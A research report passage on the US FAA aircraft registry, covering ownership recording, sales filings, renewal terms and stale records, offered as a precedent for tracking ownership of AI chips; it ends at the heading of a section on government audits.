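# The US aircraft registry as a precedent for tracking ownership of AI chips

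## What the US aircraft registry records, and why it bears on AI chips

The Civil Aviation Registry is the official record of civil aircraft in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, runs it from Oklahoma City. It covers roughly 300,000 aircraft, including airliners, business jets, helicopters, balloons and home-built two-seaters, and no other country has a larger one. It excludes military aircraft, and drones weighing under 55 pounds are registered separately. Much of what outsiders know about how the registry works comes from *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

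Countries register aircraft because a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, obliges them to. Under the convention, which the United Nations published as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it. An owner may move an aircraft from one register to another, but it cannot be validly registered in two states at once. On international flights it must carry its nationality and registration marks. US aircraft carry an N-number, a short code beginning with N, painted on the outside.

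An aircraft's nationality determines which state is responsible for it. The registering state certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly, must take steps to make it obey the local rules of the air wherever it goes, and may send observers to the inquiry if it crashes abroad. It must also tell any other member state, on request, who owns an aircraft. An inspector in Lagos who sees an N-number on an aircraft's tail therefore knows that the US government has these responsibilities.

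US law goes further than the treaty by also covering aircraft that never leave the country. An owner must register an aircraft before anyone may fly it, as the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) restates. The official purposes are safety, security and commerce, and each depends on the owner's details being right. The FAA needs a current address to send out orders for mandatory repairs, which may otherwise reach somebody who sold the aircraft years ago. Banks and buyers search the file before they lend or buy, accident investigators use it to calculate accident rates, and police use it to find out who is responsible for a suspicious flight.

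### Who may register, and what the public can see

Only an aircraft's owner may apply to register it. Eligible owners include US citizens, foreign citizens with permanent US residence, the federal government, and state and territorial governments. A company counts as a US citizen if it meets four tests: it was formed under US or state law, its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and managing officers are US citizens, US citizens own or control at least 75 per cent of the votes, and US citizens actually control the company. A company that fails those tests may still register an aircraft if it is organised and does business under US law, and if it bases and mainly uses the aircraft in the United States. This means at least 60 per cent of the aircraft's flight hours must be in US airspace, according to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing to the White House budget office.

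These tests give some foreigners a reason to register aircraft under an American name. GAO found that many foreign owners and lenders prefer US registration for its safety standards, its large aircraft market and its $5 fee, which the FAA set in 1964.

The short online record for each aircraft shows the N-number, the manufacturer's serial number, the make and model, the registered owner's name and address, and the status of the registration. The FAA also keeps a file of scanned documents, which its *About Aircraft Records* divides into information on the registered owner, on debts secured against the aircraft, and on its airworthiness. Ancillary files hold related papers such as trust agreements, and at the time of the 2020 audit even FAA safety inspectors could not open those remotely. Anyone can download the entire database of basic data, which the FAA refreshes every night, from its *Releasable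 Aircraft Database Download* page.

The FAA has begun to limit this openness. In March 2025 it started letting private owners request the removal of their names and addresses from its public websites, as Congress had required the year before (FAA, 2025). FAA's *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data* excludes government aircraft and aircraft that carry the public for hire. Owners' groups want the agency to go further. In July 2026 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and three allied bodies argued in AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026) that Congress created the registry to promote safety, establish ownership, record lenders' claims and keep the airspace orderly. They said that combining it with live flight tracking to identify owners falls outside those purposes.

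The safety concern is serious for people who carry officials or medical patients, but the letter's account of the history is incomplete. In 1988, Congress made it FAA policy to help with drug enforcement. The agency also says it keeps the record public so that buyers and lenders can trace title, which is presumably harder when the owner's name is blank.

The registry held 294,221 aircraft in 2018, and the FAA received about 71,000 applications that year. TailNumberLookup's *FAA Aircraft Registry*, a search site built on the FAA's data, showed 310,653 aircraft in the spring of 2026, of which 305,179 had active registrations. Other sites using the same data give totals a few thousand higher. In fiscal 2024 the FAA received 74,431 applications and 95,727 documents submitted as evidence of ownership. Neither figure is a count of sales, because owners use the same application form to report a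 new address or revive a cancelled registration. The number of applications each year equals about a quarter of the fleet, and an examiner spends about half an hour on each document. The FAA estimates that handling this paperwork costs the government $4.6 million a year. Application fees bring in about $349,000.

About 59 per cent of the records concerned individuals when the FAA last updated its description in 2023. The application form offers eight types of registrant, including individual, corporation and government, but has no box for a trust. The registry nonetheless included 11,364 trusts in June 2019, equivalent to about 4 per cent of the fleet, according to FAA data. Their aircraft appear in the public record under the name of an individual or a corporation.

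### Title, beneficial ownership, operation and custody

In everyday speech, four different people can be called the "owner" of an aircraft, and the law treats them very differently. The legal owner holds title, which a seller passes to a buyer with a bill of sale. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns and controls the aircraft, whatever name is on the paperwork. The operator is whoever flies or uses it. The person with custody has physical possession, and may be a hangar keeper or a repair shop. The registry works well enough when one person fills all four roles, such as a dentist who buys a Cessna, flies it at weekends and keeps it in her own hangar.

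A trust is a lawful way to split the roles. The trustor puts property into the trust. The trustee holds legal title to it and manages it for a beneficiary, who may also be the trustor.

Suppose a French hotelier with no US residence buys a jet and wants a US registration number, or N-number. He cannot register the jet himself, so he transfers it to a bank in Utah, which counts as a US citizen and registers it as trustee, with him as beneficiary. A charter firm in Geneva flies the jet, and it spends the winter in a workshop in Malta. The bank has title, the hotelier is the beneficial owner, the charter firm is the operator and the workshop has custody. Anyone who looks up the N-number finds the bank. This arrangement, called a noncitizen trust, can be legal because FAA rules cap foreigners' power over the trustee at 25 per cent but allow them a much larger share of the benefit.

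The FAA set out to record only one of these roles, and GAO describes its registry as an owner registry that is not meant to include operators. The agency relies on registered owners for the rest. They must keep up-to-date information on who is operating the aircraft, where and for what purpose, and the FAA expects certain owners to answer questions about the operator, crew and flights within five business days. To learn who was flying a jet, the FAA therefore has to wait for the registered owner, such as the bank in Utah, to find out and reply. The public data does not record custody. It lists the owner's address, but the aircraft may be on another continent.

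The registry also doesn't record beneficial owners unless they hold title in their own names. In August 2026 the Treasury stopped requiring domestic companies to file beneficial-ownership reports, as Ryan reported in *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs* (2026). From those filings, the Treasury might have learned who was behind the many US companies that own aircraft.

Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of aircraft* (2009), a certificate of registration is not evidence of ownership in a legal proceeding over who owns the aircraft, though it is conclusive evidence of the aircraft's nationality for international purposes. The regulations in FAA's *Aircraft Registration* repeat this rule and add that the agency does not issue certificates of ownership or endorse ownership information on the certificate of registration.

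The registry still helps establish ownership because it keeps a file of documents behind each certificate. According to the FAA, the bills of sale and other documents in that file can serve as evidence in court. A careful buyer reads them to check the chain of title, the unbroken series of transfers from the last registered owner. The registry issues certificates of nationality and keeps a public record of claims to title, but the government does not guarantee that those claims are valid.

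### The case for comparing aircraft with chips

AI accelerators are the specialised chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that developers use to train and run AI models. Several researchers have proposed an official record of who owns each one, which this report calls an ownership ledger. Under *OHGOOD*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, the manufacturer would enter each new chip under a unique identifier. Buyer and seller would confirm every sale, perhaps within seven days, and owners would report chips that they rented out, destroyed or lost. Companies would have to declare who really controls them. The ledger is meant to let a government see who has enough chips to train the most capable and riskiest models. In aircraft terms, it would cover title, beneficial ownership and part of operation, because owners would report rentals and the customer who rents a chip from a cloud provider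 is the one using it.

Aircraft registration is a fair test of ownership tracking for AI chips because aircraft and chips are both expensive, mobile and often resold. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry, and *OHGOOD* predicts that owners who upgrade will mostly sell their old ones. The FAA's job is easier in some respects, because an aircraft is large, needs somewhere to land, and has its number on the outside. If an aircraft registry still becomes outdated or hides the real owner, a chip registry built on the same kind of paperwork probably would too. However, a handful of firms make nearly all AI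 accelerators, which gives a regulator a starting point and weakens this inference. A flawless aircraft registry would also be only weak evidence that a chip registry could work, because chips are small enough to fit in a suitcase.

Advocates of chip tracking have generally cited precedents other than aircraft registries. An article in the magazine Asterisk cites nuclear material, company shares and cars. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also makes the nuclear comparison, and the research group Convergence Analysis points to US arms-export rules. Longterm Wiki does mention aircraft registries, but as a precedent for registering AI models rather than chips. No chip-tracking proposal appears to have cited the FAA's registry, so there is no earlier literature to check this comparison against.

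The evidence on how well the registry works is uneven. The filing rules set out what an owner must do after a sale, but not how many owners comply. The FAA's 2010 decision to make owners renew their registrations, and the later move from a three-year to a seven-year term, are more informative because they allow some comparison of before and after. Audits come closest to measuring error. For its 2020 report, GAO checked registry addresses against postal data and sent investigators to some of them. Criminal cases show in detail how people have abused the system but are a poor guide to how often it happens. GAO chose its six case studies after an initial review of more than 1,200 publications and reports, and warned against generalising from them. Enforcement shows what the FAA does once it knows about a problem. By April 2024, according to GAO's *Aircraft Registrations* (2024), the agency had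 carried out three of the fifteen recommendations it had accepted four years earlier.

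## How the registry records a sale

The FAA takes no part in the sale of an aircraft and normally finds out about it only when the buyer or seller sends in paperwork. Federal regulations set out what they must send. Part 47 covers aircraft registration, and Part 49 covers the recording of documents about who owns an aircraft and who has lent money against it.

### What the buyer files

The seller signs a bill of sale, usually on the FAA's own form (AC Form 8050-2). The buyer fills in an Aircraft Registration Application (AC Form 8050-1) and sends both documents to the FAA with a $5 fee. Under the FAA's current regulations, the application must give the owner's legal name and the aircraft's N-number, and a buyer who is a US citizen certifies their citizenship on the form.

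"Owner" has a slightly wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes a buyer who is paying in instalments and has taken delivery of the aircraft under a contract that leaves title with the seller until the last payment. That buyer may register the aircraft by filing the contract in place of a bill of sale. Other documents are needed when the previous owner cannot or will not sign. A lender who has repossessed an aircraft files a certificate of repossession, a buyer at a sheriff's auction files a bill of sale signed by the sheriff, and somebody who buys from a dead owner's estate normally adds the court papers that appointed the executor.

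Buyers can fly while the FAA considers their application. If the aircraft was last registered in the US and still has an N-number, the buyer carries the second copy of the application on board as temporary authority. This authority lasts until the certificate arrives or the FAA turns the application down, but no longer than 12 months after the FAA receives the first application following the last registered owner's sale. If the aircraft is resold during that time, the new buyer's application doesn't restart the 12 months.

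Temporary authority is valid only within the United States. The Chicago Convention requires an aircraft on an international flight to carry its certificate of registration, so other countries need not accept a copy of an application form. A buyer who has to fly abroad before the certificate arrives can file a Declaration of International Operations. According to the FAA's *Index to Aircraft Registration and Recordation Processes*, a manual for the examiners who handle applications, the declaration identifies the aircraft, the flight's date and its places of departure and arrival, and the applicant makes it under penalty of perjury. The FAA can then fax a temporary certificate that is good for 30 days, including on international flights. It issues these only to registered owners, so the application presumably has to pass examination first.

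Registration takes effect on the day the FAA decides the papers meet its requirements. The new certificate is dated that day and expires seven years after the end of that month, unless something ends it sooner.

### What the seller reports, and what happens if nobody does

A sale ends the seller's registration at once, whether or not the FAA knows about it. Under section 47.41, the seller then has 21 days to notify the agency. A seller with a paper certificate fills in the back and returns it or, if the certificate is missing, sends a statement explaining why. A seller who received the certificate electronically can notify the agency by email.

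Part 47 sets no deadline for a buyer to apply for registration, though it forbids flying an unregistered aircraft. Someone who buys a half-restored biplane and keeps it in a barn can lawfully leave it unregistered for years.

The record of a sale depends on which party files. If only the buyer applies for registration, the FAA still updates the record, because the bill of sale identifies both parties. If only the seller reports the sale, the FAA knows that the aircraft has been sold but cannot register a new owner. Its manual classes such aircraft as "sale reported". If no application arrives within six months of the first notice, the regulations provide for cancelling the aircraft's N-number.

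If the buyer doesn't register the aircraft and the seller doesn't report the sale, the old owner's name and address stay in the record with nothing to suggest that they are out of date. They can remain there until the registration comes up for renewal or some other event prompts a filing.

The seller must report the sale but has little reason to do so, having already been paid and having no further use for the certificate. Part 47 itself sets no penalty for late notice. The main benefit of sending notice is that the FAA and the police stop treating the seller as the person responsible for the aircraft. A buyer who wants to fly legally or borrow against the aircraft has much stronger reasons to file.

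The FAA also relies on owners to report address changes. An owner who moves has 30 days to tell the FAA in writing, and one who uses a post office box must also give a physical address and keep it up to date.

### What an examiner checks

Examiners check that the N-number, manufacturer, model and serial number match across the papers and the FAA's database. They also check that the applicant has ticked only one type of registration and is the buyer named on the bill of sale.

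The manual has detailed rules on how closely names must match. Examiners may accept "Lawrence" for "Laurance" and "Flight" for "Flite", because the words sound the same. The rules are stricter for limited liability companies, where examiners may overlook little more than punctuation or an ampersand in place of "and". If John Smith registered an aircraft and John Smith Jr. is now selling it, the examiner should ask for a complete chain of title, because the aircraft may have passed from the father's estate to his son without anyone filing the papers.

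The FAA rejects many applications because of how the forms are filled out. Forms must be complete, the applicant's name and signature must agree, and the signer's printed name must be present and legible. Since 2008, the FAA has also refused forms altered with correction fluid. The FAA (2025) put the number of applications at 76,440 a year, of which it rejected 16,116, or about one in five. This rejection rate is good evidence that examiners read the forms closely, but weak evidence of how many false statements they catch, since a careful forger will make the names match.

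The registry checks the chain of title, and a missing link is enough to hold up registration. This makes it harder for a stranger to register an aircraft with a bill of sale from someone who never owned it. The check works less well against a forged signature of the real owner.

The FAA takes other facts largely on the applicant's word. A US citizen certifies citizenship by completing part of the form. Under the manual, examiners should check that an address is complete, refusing "Main Street" but accepting a street with a house number. The FAA has required a physical address since 1994 so that it can find the owner in a safety or security matter, although a complete address may still be false. A company that does not count as a US citizen must file its certificate of incorporation, and the manual allows a plain photocopy. Under the regulations, the FAA issues the registration certificate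 to whoever "appears to be the owner" on the evidence submitted. Government auditors later found that fraudulent papers had passed these checks.

Lying to obtain a registration certificate is a federal crime under 49 U.S.C. 46306, punishable by up to three years in prison, or five if the offence is connected with transporting illegal drugs. The registration is also invalid if the applicant did not own the aircraft or acquired it through a sham transaction meant to avoid the registration law.

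### Why buyers and lenders want to file

Besides registering aircraft, the FAA must run a system for recording documents that affect interests in them, under section 44107 of the U.S. Code. These documents include bills of sale, mortgages, leases and notices of tax liens, according to *Applicability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The FAA receives roughly 25,000 documents for recording each year, in addition to applications. An examiner records each document by marking it with a number, a date and a time.

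Under section 44108 of the U.S. Code (*Validity of conveyances, leases, and security instruments*), an unfiled bill of sale or mortgage is valid only against the person who made it, that person's heirs, and anyone who actually knew about it. Once recorded, the document is generally valid against everybody from the date of filing.

Suppose a pilot pays $200,000 for an aircraft but doesn't file the bill of sale with the registry. A week later the seller sells the same aircraft to a second buyer, who doesn't know about the first sale and files immediately. The pilot can still enforce his bill of sale against the seller, who may be hard to find by then, but on the face of the statute he cannot enforce it against the second buyer.

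Filing early is therefore valuable and cheap. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Effective date of filing for recordation*, a document counts as filed when the registry receives it, so a buyer whose bill of sale is eventually recorded is protected during the weeks the examiners take to reach it. Recording a bill of sale is free if it arrives with a registration application and the $5 registration fee. Otherwise it costs $5 per aircraft, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fees for recording*.

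Lenders have the same worry, because if a bank does not file its mortgage, the borrower could sell the aircraft to an innocent buyer or pledge it to another bank. To record the mortgage, the bank generally needs the borrower to be the registered owner. Otherwise, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the borrower's registration application and evidence of ownership to accompany the loan agreement, with exceptions that include aircraft dealers. If the FAA's records do not show the seller as owner, anyone recording the sale must supply bills of sale for every transfer since the last registered owner, under section 49.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). A bank financing such a purchase will probably insist that somebody find any missing bills of sale before it lends the money.

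The strongest pressure towards an accurate record probably comes from people protecting their own money. That pressure is weak where nobody's money depends on the file showing clear title. A buyer who pays cash, trusts the seller and has no plans to borrow may see no need to file. The pressure also does little to reveal beneficial owners, because a lender wants to know who holds title and whether its own claim comes first, and the French hotelier's bank in Utah can satisfy it on both points.

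Nor does recording prove that a document is genuine, so a buyer still has to judge whether the signatures and dates make sense.

### An unreported sale: A, B and C

Suppose A owns a Cessna whose registration certificate runs until 30 June 2030. She sells it to B for cash and forgets to notify the FAA. B files nothing and later sells it to C.

| Date | What happens | What the FAA's record shows |
|---|---|---|
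| 3 March 2025 | A signs a bill of sale to B | A is the registered owner |
| 24 March 2025 | A's 21 days run out | A is the registered owner |
| 10 November 2025 | B signs a bill of sale to C | A is the registered owner |
| 17 November 2025 | The FAA receives C's application, with B's bill of sale | A is the last registered owner; C's application is pending |
| 12 January 2026 | The FAA receives the missing bill of sale from A to B | C's application is still pending |
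| 2 February 2026 | The FAA accepts the papers | C is the registered owner until 28 February 2033 |

For eight months the registry listed A as the owner, though A no longer had any interest in the aircraft. B was never its registered owner, though his name appears in the file on the two bills of sale. Any flight he made was illegal, because he had neither a registration certificate nor the temporary authority that comes with applying for one. If the FAA had ordered an urgent repair that summer, it would have written to A. If A had dishonestly sold the aircraft a second time, B could have lost it to a buyer who filed the bill of sale.

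When C applies for registration, the eCFR's *Aircraft last previously registered in the United States* (section 47.35) requires him to document each consecutive transfer from the last registered owner, A, to himself. Because he bought from B, he needs A's bill of sale to B as well as B's to him. If he had bought directly from A, he would have needed only her bill of sale. If B kept the one from A, C can file both. If B lost it, C may have to track down A, whom he may never have met, and ask her to sign a replacement.

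If that fails, section 47.35 lets C file an affidavit explaining why he cannot produce the document, along with any other evidence that the sale took place, such as a bank transfer from B to A. The FAA then decides whether the evidence is satisfactory. Without an exception like this, one lost document could keep an aircraft unregistered forever, but it also means that an official sometimes has to judge an account of a sale that nobody documented properly.

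C could be worse off if A had reported the sale as required. Suppose the FAA received her notice on 20 March 2025. The record would have shown a reported sale, and the N-number would have been due for cancellation on 20 September because B still had not applied. By November, C would be buying an aircraft with no number. He would have to request one, and his application would not give him temporary authority to fly. The old number would be unavailable for five years unless somebody had reserved it before the cancellation, so he would probably have to repaint the tail too. B's neglect would have caused these problems, but C could have avoided them by searching the record before he bought.

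Suppose A sells an aircraft to B and signs a bill of sale with the buyer's name left blank. B could resell the aircraft to C and pass on the same bill, and C could write in his own name. The file would then show a direct sale from A to C. Section 47.35 requires evidence of every intervening transfer, but an examiner who compares documents cannot detect an owner whose name is on none of them.

### Dealers, exports and scrapped aircraft

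Registering every aircraft bought for resale would be tedious, so a dealer may instead obtain a Dealer's Aircraft Registration Certificate and use it for any aircraft the dealer owns. The certificate costs $10 a year, and extra copies cost $2 each. The dealer must be a US citizen under the tests described earlier, have an established place of business in the country, and be substantially engaged in making or selling aircraft.

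A dealer's certificate covers only test flights and flights connected with a sale, and a prospective buyer may fly only under the direct supervision of the dealer or the dealer's agent. The certificate is valid only in the United States, except for delivery flights to foreign purchasers. Before flying an aircraft on the certificate, a dealer who is not its manufacturer must send the FAA evidence of ownership, such as a bill of sale, so an aircraft that the dealer never flies may change hands without a filing. The eventual buyer will then need both the bill of sale to the dealer and the one from the dealer.

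Exports are better documented. The certificate holder asks the FAA in writing to cancel the certificate, describes the aircraft and names the destination country. The holder must also show that anyone with a recorded claim on the aircraft has been paid or has agreed to the export. Under the Cape Town treaty, which protects lenders who finance aircraft, an owner can give a lender sole authority to request deregistration for export. If that authorisation is on file, the FAA will refuse a request from anyone else. After cancelling the registration, the FAA notifies the destination country.

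The other country's registry provides a further check. When an aircraft is brought to the United States, the FAA requires evidence that its foreign registration has ended, such as a statement from the official who runs the foreign registry. If the destination country applies a similar rule, the new owner of an exported aircraft cannot register it there until the American record is closed. Two governments and often a bank then have reasons to make sure the paperwork is done. These checks miss an aircraft whose owner takes it abroad without telling the FAA and never registers it there.

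Registration ends when an aircraft is totally destroyed or scrapped, and the owner has the usual 21 days to report it. Unlike a sale or an export, scrapping involves no buyer who needs a certificate and no foreign registry that needs the US registration cancelled, so the aircraft stays in the record if its owner forgets to report it.

The owner's death presents a similar problem. Registration ends 30 days after the certificate holder dies, and the executor or an heir has 60 days from the death to tell the FAA. A grieving family could easily overlook an old aircraft in a rented hangar.

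### Digital filing since January 2025

Until recently, the FAA slowed this process by requiring original documents. Buyers could not upload a scan of a bill of sale signed in ink, because the FAA would reject it as a copy. Even a digitally signed bill of sale had to be printed and mailed to Oklahoma City. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) pressed the agency to change the system on behalf of frustrated members, and in 2024 Congress ordered the agency to complete the change, according to AOPA's *FAA streamlines aircraft registration*.

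On 17 January 2025 the FAA issued two rules that took effect immediately. One allows people to file copies and digital documents for most purposes, including through CARES, the agency's new online system. It also ends the stamping of incoming papers with the date and time, since the software records both. People may still send originals by post. The FAA estimates that filers could save up to $152,160 a year in total on postage, or $1.50 per filing.

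The second rule makes electronic certificates the default, though an applicant may still ask for paper. According to the FAA's *Electronic Issuance of Aircraft Registration and Dealer Certificates* (2025), the agency had been mailing more than 5,000 certificates a month, and each took about 7 to 10 business days to arrive. The rule also lets sellers report a sale by email. Aircraft must generally still carry a certificate.

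Both rules make filing easier, so owners who were put off by having to use the post, or whose scans the FAA used to reject, should be more likely to file. The FAA says explicitly that the rules don't change applicants' obligations. The seller still has 21 days to report the sale, and the buyer still has no deadline. If neither of them reports it, nothing in the rules alerts the FAA to the sale.

Electronic certificates also remove a small safeguard. A seller who returned a paper certificate no longer had the original to show anybody. An electronic one can be copied and printed indefinitely, and the FAA decided that making people return or destroy it would be impractical. Using an invalid certificate remains illegal, and the agency points out that anyone can look up an aircraft's current status online by its N-number. But a search for A's Cessna would have shown a valid registration in her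 name for months after she sold it.

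## Renewal every three years, then seven, and its effect on stale records

Unreported sales usually come to light when the aircraft's registration certificate expires, but until October 2010 certificates never expired. The FAA then made owners renew every three years or lose their registration, and in January 2023 it lengthened the term to seven years.

### Why a third of the records were wrong

About one-third of the registry's 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate before renewal began, according to the FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the rule that introduced renewal. Owners had sold or scrapped their aircraft, moved, or died, and nobody had told the agency, though the regulations required it. About 17,000 other aircraft had been listed as sold for more than six months without a new owner completing registration.

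From 1970 until January 1978, the FAA required aircraft owners to file a report every year confirming their details. After that, it asked only owners who had not been in touch for three years. According to the FAA's *Methodology for the 2012 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey*, information about owners and addresses then became less accurate, and the registry kept aircraft that the FAA would have removed under annual reporting. The document gives no figures, but this is an earlier case of less frequent checks leading to worse records.

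The three-yearly report failed largely because the FAA had no good way to deal with owners who didn't reply. It could revoke their registrations, but many of the revocation orders came back undelivered. Since a new owner might still be flying the aircraft, the FAA kept it in the database to avoid giving its N-number to another aircraft. The FAA later described enforcement as slow, expensive and often inconclusive. It also stopped expecting replies from owners whose details hadn't changed, so a missing reply could mean either that nothing had changed or that the owner had died years earlier.

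Under the renewal requirement, a registration lapses if the owner doesn't respond. In the example of A's unreported sale to B, the FAA sends the renewal notice to A, who may report the sale or pass the notice on to B. If she throws it away, the FAA stops treating her as the current owner once the registration lapses. The record stays wrong only if she renews the registration of an aircraft she no longer owns.

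FAA officials told GAO that renewal brings stale records to light. It prompts people to report old sales, new owners to apply for registration, and the registry to cancel records of aircraft that have been destroyed, scrapped or exported. It also updates addresses.

### Re-registering the whole fleet

The FAA spread the work over three years by grouping certificates by month of issue. Those issued in any March expired on 31 March 2011, those issued in any April expired on 30 June 2011, and so on each quarter until the February certificates expired on 31 December 2013. Owners had three months to file, and the window closed two months before expiry to leave time for processing. They paid $5, and could file online if nothing had changed.

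An owner who missed the expiry date could no longer legally fly the aircraft. The registry waited 30 days, wrote to the owner if it had a good address, and allowed another 60 days for a reply before an examiner cancelled the N-number.

The FAA chose a three-year term after comparing it with longer ones. The costs below are in 2007 dollars and include costs to both owners and the government.

| System | Projected error rate | Inaccurate records | Cost over 20 years |
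|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry, three-yearly reports | 36.5% | 132,100 | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every seven years | 21.7% | 68,900 | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every five years | 12.5% | 37,600 | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every three years | 5.7% | 18,800 | $29.9 million |

On these projections, a seven-year term would have cost less than the old system and removed nearly half the errors. Choosing three years instead of seven added a projected $22.4 million in costs over 20 years and left about 50,000 fewer inaccurate records, or roughly $22 a year for each error avoided. That seems a reasonable price for knowing whom to contact about a dangerous fault.

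Several owners complained that the rule penalised people who had kept their records up to date. Some wanted the FAA to instead fine owners who ignored the old reports, but the agency replied that it already had that power. Others suggested renewal every five years, to match the schedule on which lenders renew their filings, or every seven, to match inspections of ageing aircraft. The FAA answered that neither schedule was related to the accuracy of its records.

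### What the cancellations do and don't prove

The registry shrank by 20 per cent, from 360,055 aircraft in 2010 to 286,989 at the end of 2020. The FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2022) attributes this mainly to re-registration. More aircraft must have left the registry than the net fall of 73,066, because new ones joined during the decade.

Counts made during the programme support the FAA's explanation. *The Effect of Re-Registration* (Wanttaja, 2013), posted on a forum for amateur aircraft builders, used the agency's data files to count 72,888 aircraft removed between 1 October 2010 and 15 November 2013. The same files showed only about 28,000 cancellations between 1950 and the start of the programme. Not all removals were overdue corrections, since about 22 per cent of the cancelled Cessnas had been exported.

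The FAA was slow to cancel expired registrations. Flying's *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear* reported that 36,803 were still waiting on 1 March 2013 because examiners were giving priority to people who had filed. The clean-up also missed some much older cases. GAO found that the FAA revoked one company's registrations for five aircraft in 1971 but did not remove them from the registry until 2019.

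This is good evidence that the registry held tens of thousands of dead records, and that expiry removed them when decades of reminders had not. It is weaker evidence about the error rate. The number of cancellations cannot confirm the 5.7 per cent forecast, because renewal corrects some bad records without cancelling them, and some of the cancelled records were accurate.

A cancelled record may also belong to an aircraft that still exists. Of the 32,186 aircraft with expired registrations at the end of 2012, the FAA found that 2,310, or 7 per cent, had been re-registered or had a reported sale or pending application by the end of March 2013. One contributor to Wanttaja's discussion described a man who often flew his Cessna 172 and had forgotten to renew its registration.

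The FAA expected this, which is partly why it keeps most cancelled N-numbers out of use for five years. Police who see a cancelled aircraft can find out that it has no valid registration, but not who has it now. Cancellation makes the registry a more accurate list of registered aircraft without necessarily adding any information about the ones removed.

Renewed records can still be wrong, because renewal is much better at catching people who forget to file than people who lie. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety and Security* (2013) that the FAA did not check re-registrations against the original records. GAO later found that the agency does not review eligibility documents when individuals certify that nothing has changed. Somebody who registered an aircraft under a false name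 could therefore keep it registered by repeating the lie. Auditors later found many faulty addresses in the registry, even after several years of renewals.

### The change to seven years

Aviation associations persuaded Congress that renewing every three years was too onerous for private owners, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Aircraft Re-Registration Period*. Section 556 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 ordered the agency to begin writing a rule that would give noncommercial general aviation aircraft a seven-year registration term. General aviation is, roughly, civil flying outside the scheduled airlines, and the noncommercial part includes people who fly their own small planes for pleasure.

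The FAA went further and gave every aircraft, including airliners, a seven-year registration. It has no list of noncommercial aircraft and does not ask applicants how they will use their aircraft. An aircraft may also carry paying passengers one day and its owner's family the next. The agency saw no measurable benefit in keeping commercial aircraft on a shorter term.

The FAA received twelve comments, three of which proposed a different approach to the registration term. The agency rejected those proposals because Congress had required seven years (Federal Register, 2023). That reason is weak for commercial aircraft, which Congress had not included in the requirement. The seven-year rule took effect on 23 January 2023.

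The FAA expected renewals to fall from about 78,000 a year to 34,000, saving owners $784,344 a year in fees and time. That is about $3.33 a year for each of the 235,304 aircraft in its calculation.

The stronger argument for the seven-year term is that owners have fewer deadlines to miss. A lapse grounds the aircraft, and during the 2010 rulemaking owners and lenders worried that it could also invalidate insurance or breach a loan agreement. The FAA explains that an owner whose renewal arrives late must apply again. Lapses also damage the record, because aircraft drop off the list even when the FAA knows who owns them. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that use business aircraft, welcomed the change, and NBAA (2023) quoted a lawyer who called it an excellent solution to the registry's backlog.

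GAO warned in 2020 that a seven-year term could reduce the benefits of renewal for data quality, though it then expected the change to cover only noncommercial general aviation. The FAA's 2022 analysis doesn't estimate this effect. It found no added costs and no reduction in public safety, and assessed no other impacts besides the savings and the lost fees. But in 2010 the FAA had projected that a seven-year term would leave more than three times as many inaccurate records as a three-year one. It didn't explain why it abandoned that projection, though it may have had good reasons.

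As a safeguard, the rule now lets the FAA require a new application and fee before a certificate expires, but only after it finds that the owner's information is wrong. The agency said that it had struggled to correct inaccurate records without this power.

The FAA also extended certificates already in force to seven years from the date of issue. Those issued in 2019 now expire in 2026, and those issued in 2022 expire in 2029. On that schedule, no certificate reached its expiry date between 23 January 2023 and the start of 2026, so the routine check stopped for about three years. By the spring of 2026, the registry held roughly 24,000 more aircraft than at the end of 2020. Some of the growth is presumably new aircraft, and the two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the total would also have grown if stale records had stopped dropping out.

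### How much the longer term could matter

A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose each aircraft has a constant chance of an unreported sale, at a rate of u per year, and only renewal corrects the record. Every record is right on the day of renewal. After t years, the share of records that are still right is e^(−ut), so the share that are stale is 1 − e^(−ut). If renewal dates are spread evenly over a term of T years, the average stale share across the whole registry is:

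1 − (1 − e^(−uT))/(uT)

If u = 0.06, or about six unreported sales a year for every hundred aircraft, the average stale share is about 8.5 per cent with a three-year term and 18.3 per cent with a seven-year term. In a registry of 300,000 aircraft, those shares amount to roughly 25,000 and 55,000 stale records. Records are more likely to be stale close to renewal, and a seven-year certificate about to expire has a 34 per cent chance of naming the wrong owner.

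The value of 0.06 is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured u. The model also assumes that renewal always corrects the record, which is too optimistic if former owners renew by mistake or dishonestly. It is too pessimistic in ignoring buyers who file late but voluntarily, perhaps because they want a loan. It also leaves out deaths, scrapped aircraft and changes of address, and it assumes the registry has reached a steady state, which the extension of existing certificates has delayed.

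The FAA's 2010 projections rise more steeply than the model's. To match them, u would have to be about 0.04 for the 5.7 per cent at three years and about 0.07 for the 21.7 per cent at seven. The FAA counted more kinds of error, so the two sets of figures needn't agree. By both estimates, the longer term at least doubles the number of bad records.

The FAA could measure the rate fairly cheaply instead of assuming it. It already surveys a sample of general aviation owners every year about how much they fly, and it could also ask whether they still own the aircraft. However, owners with out-of-date addresses would be the hardest to reach.

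## What government audits found in the records

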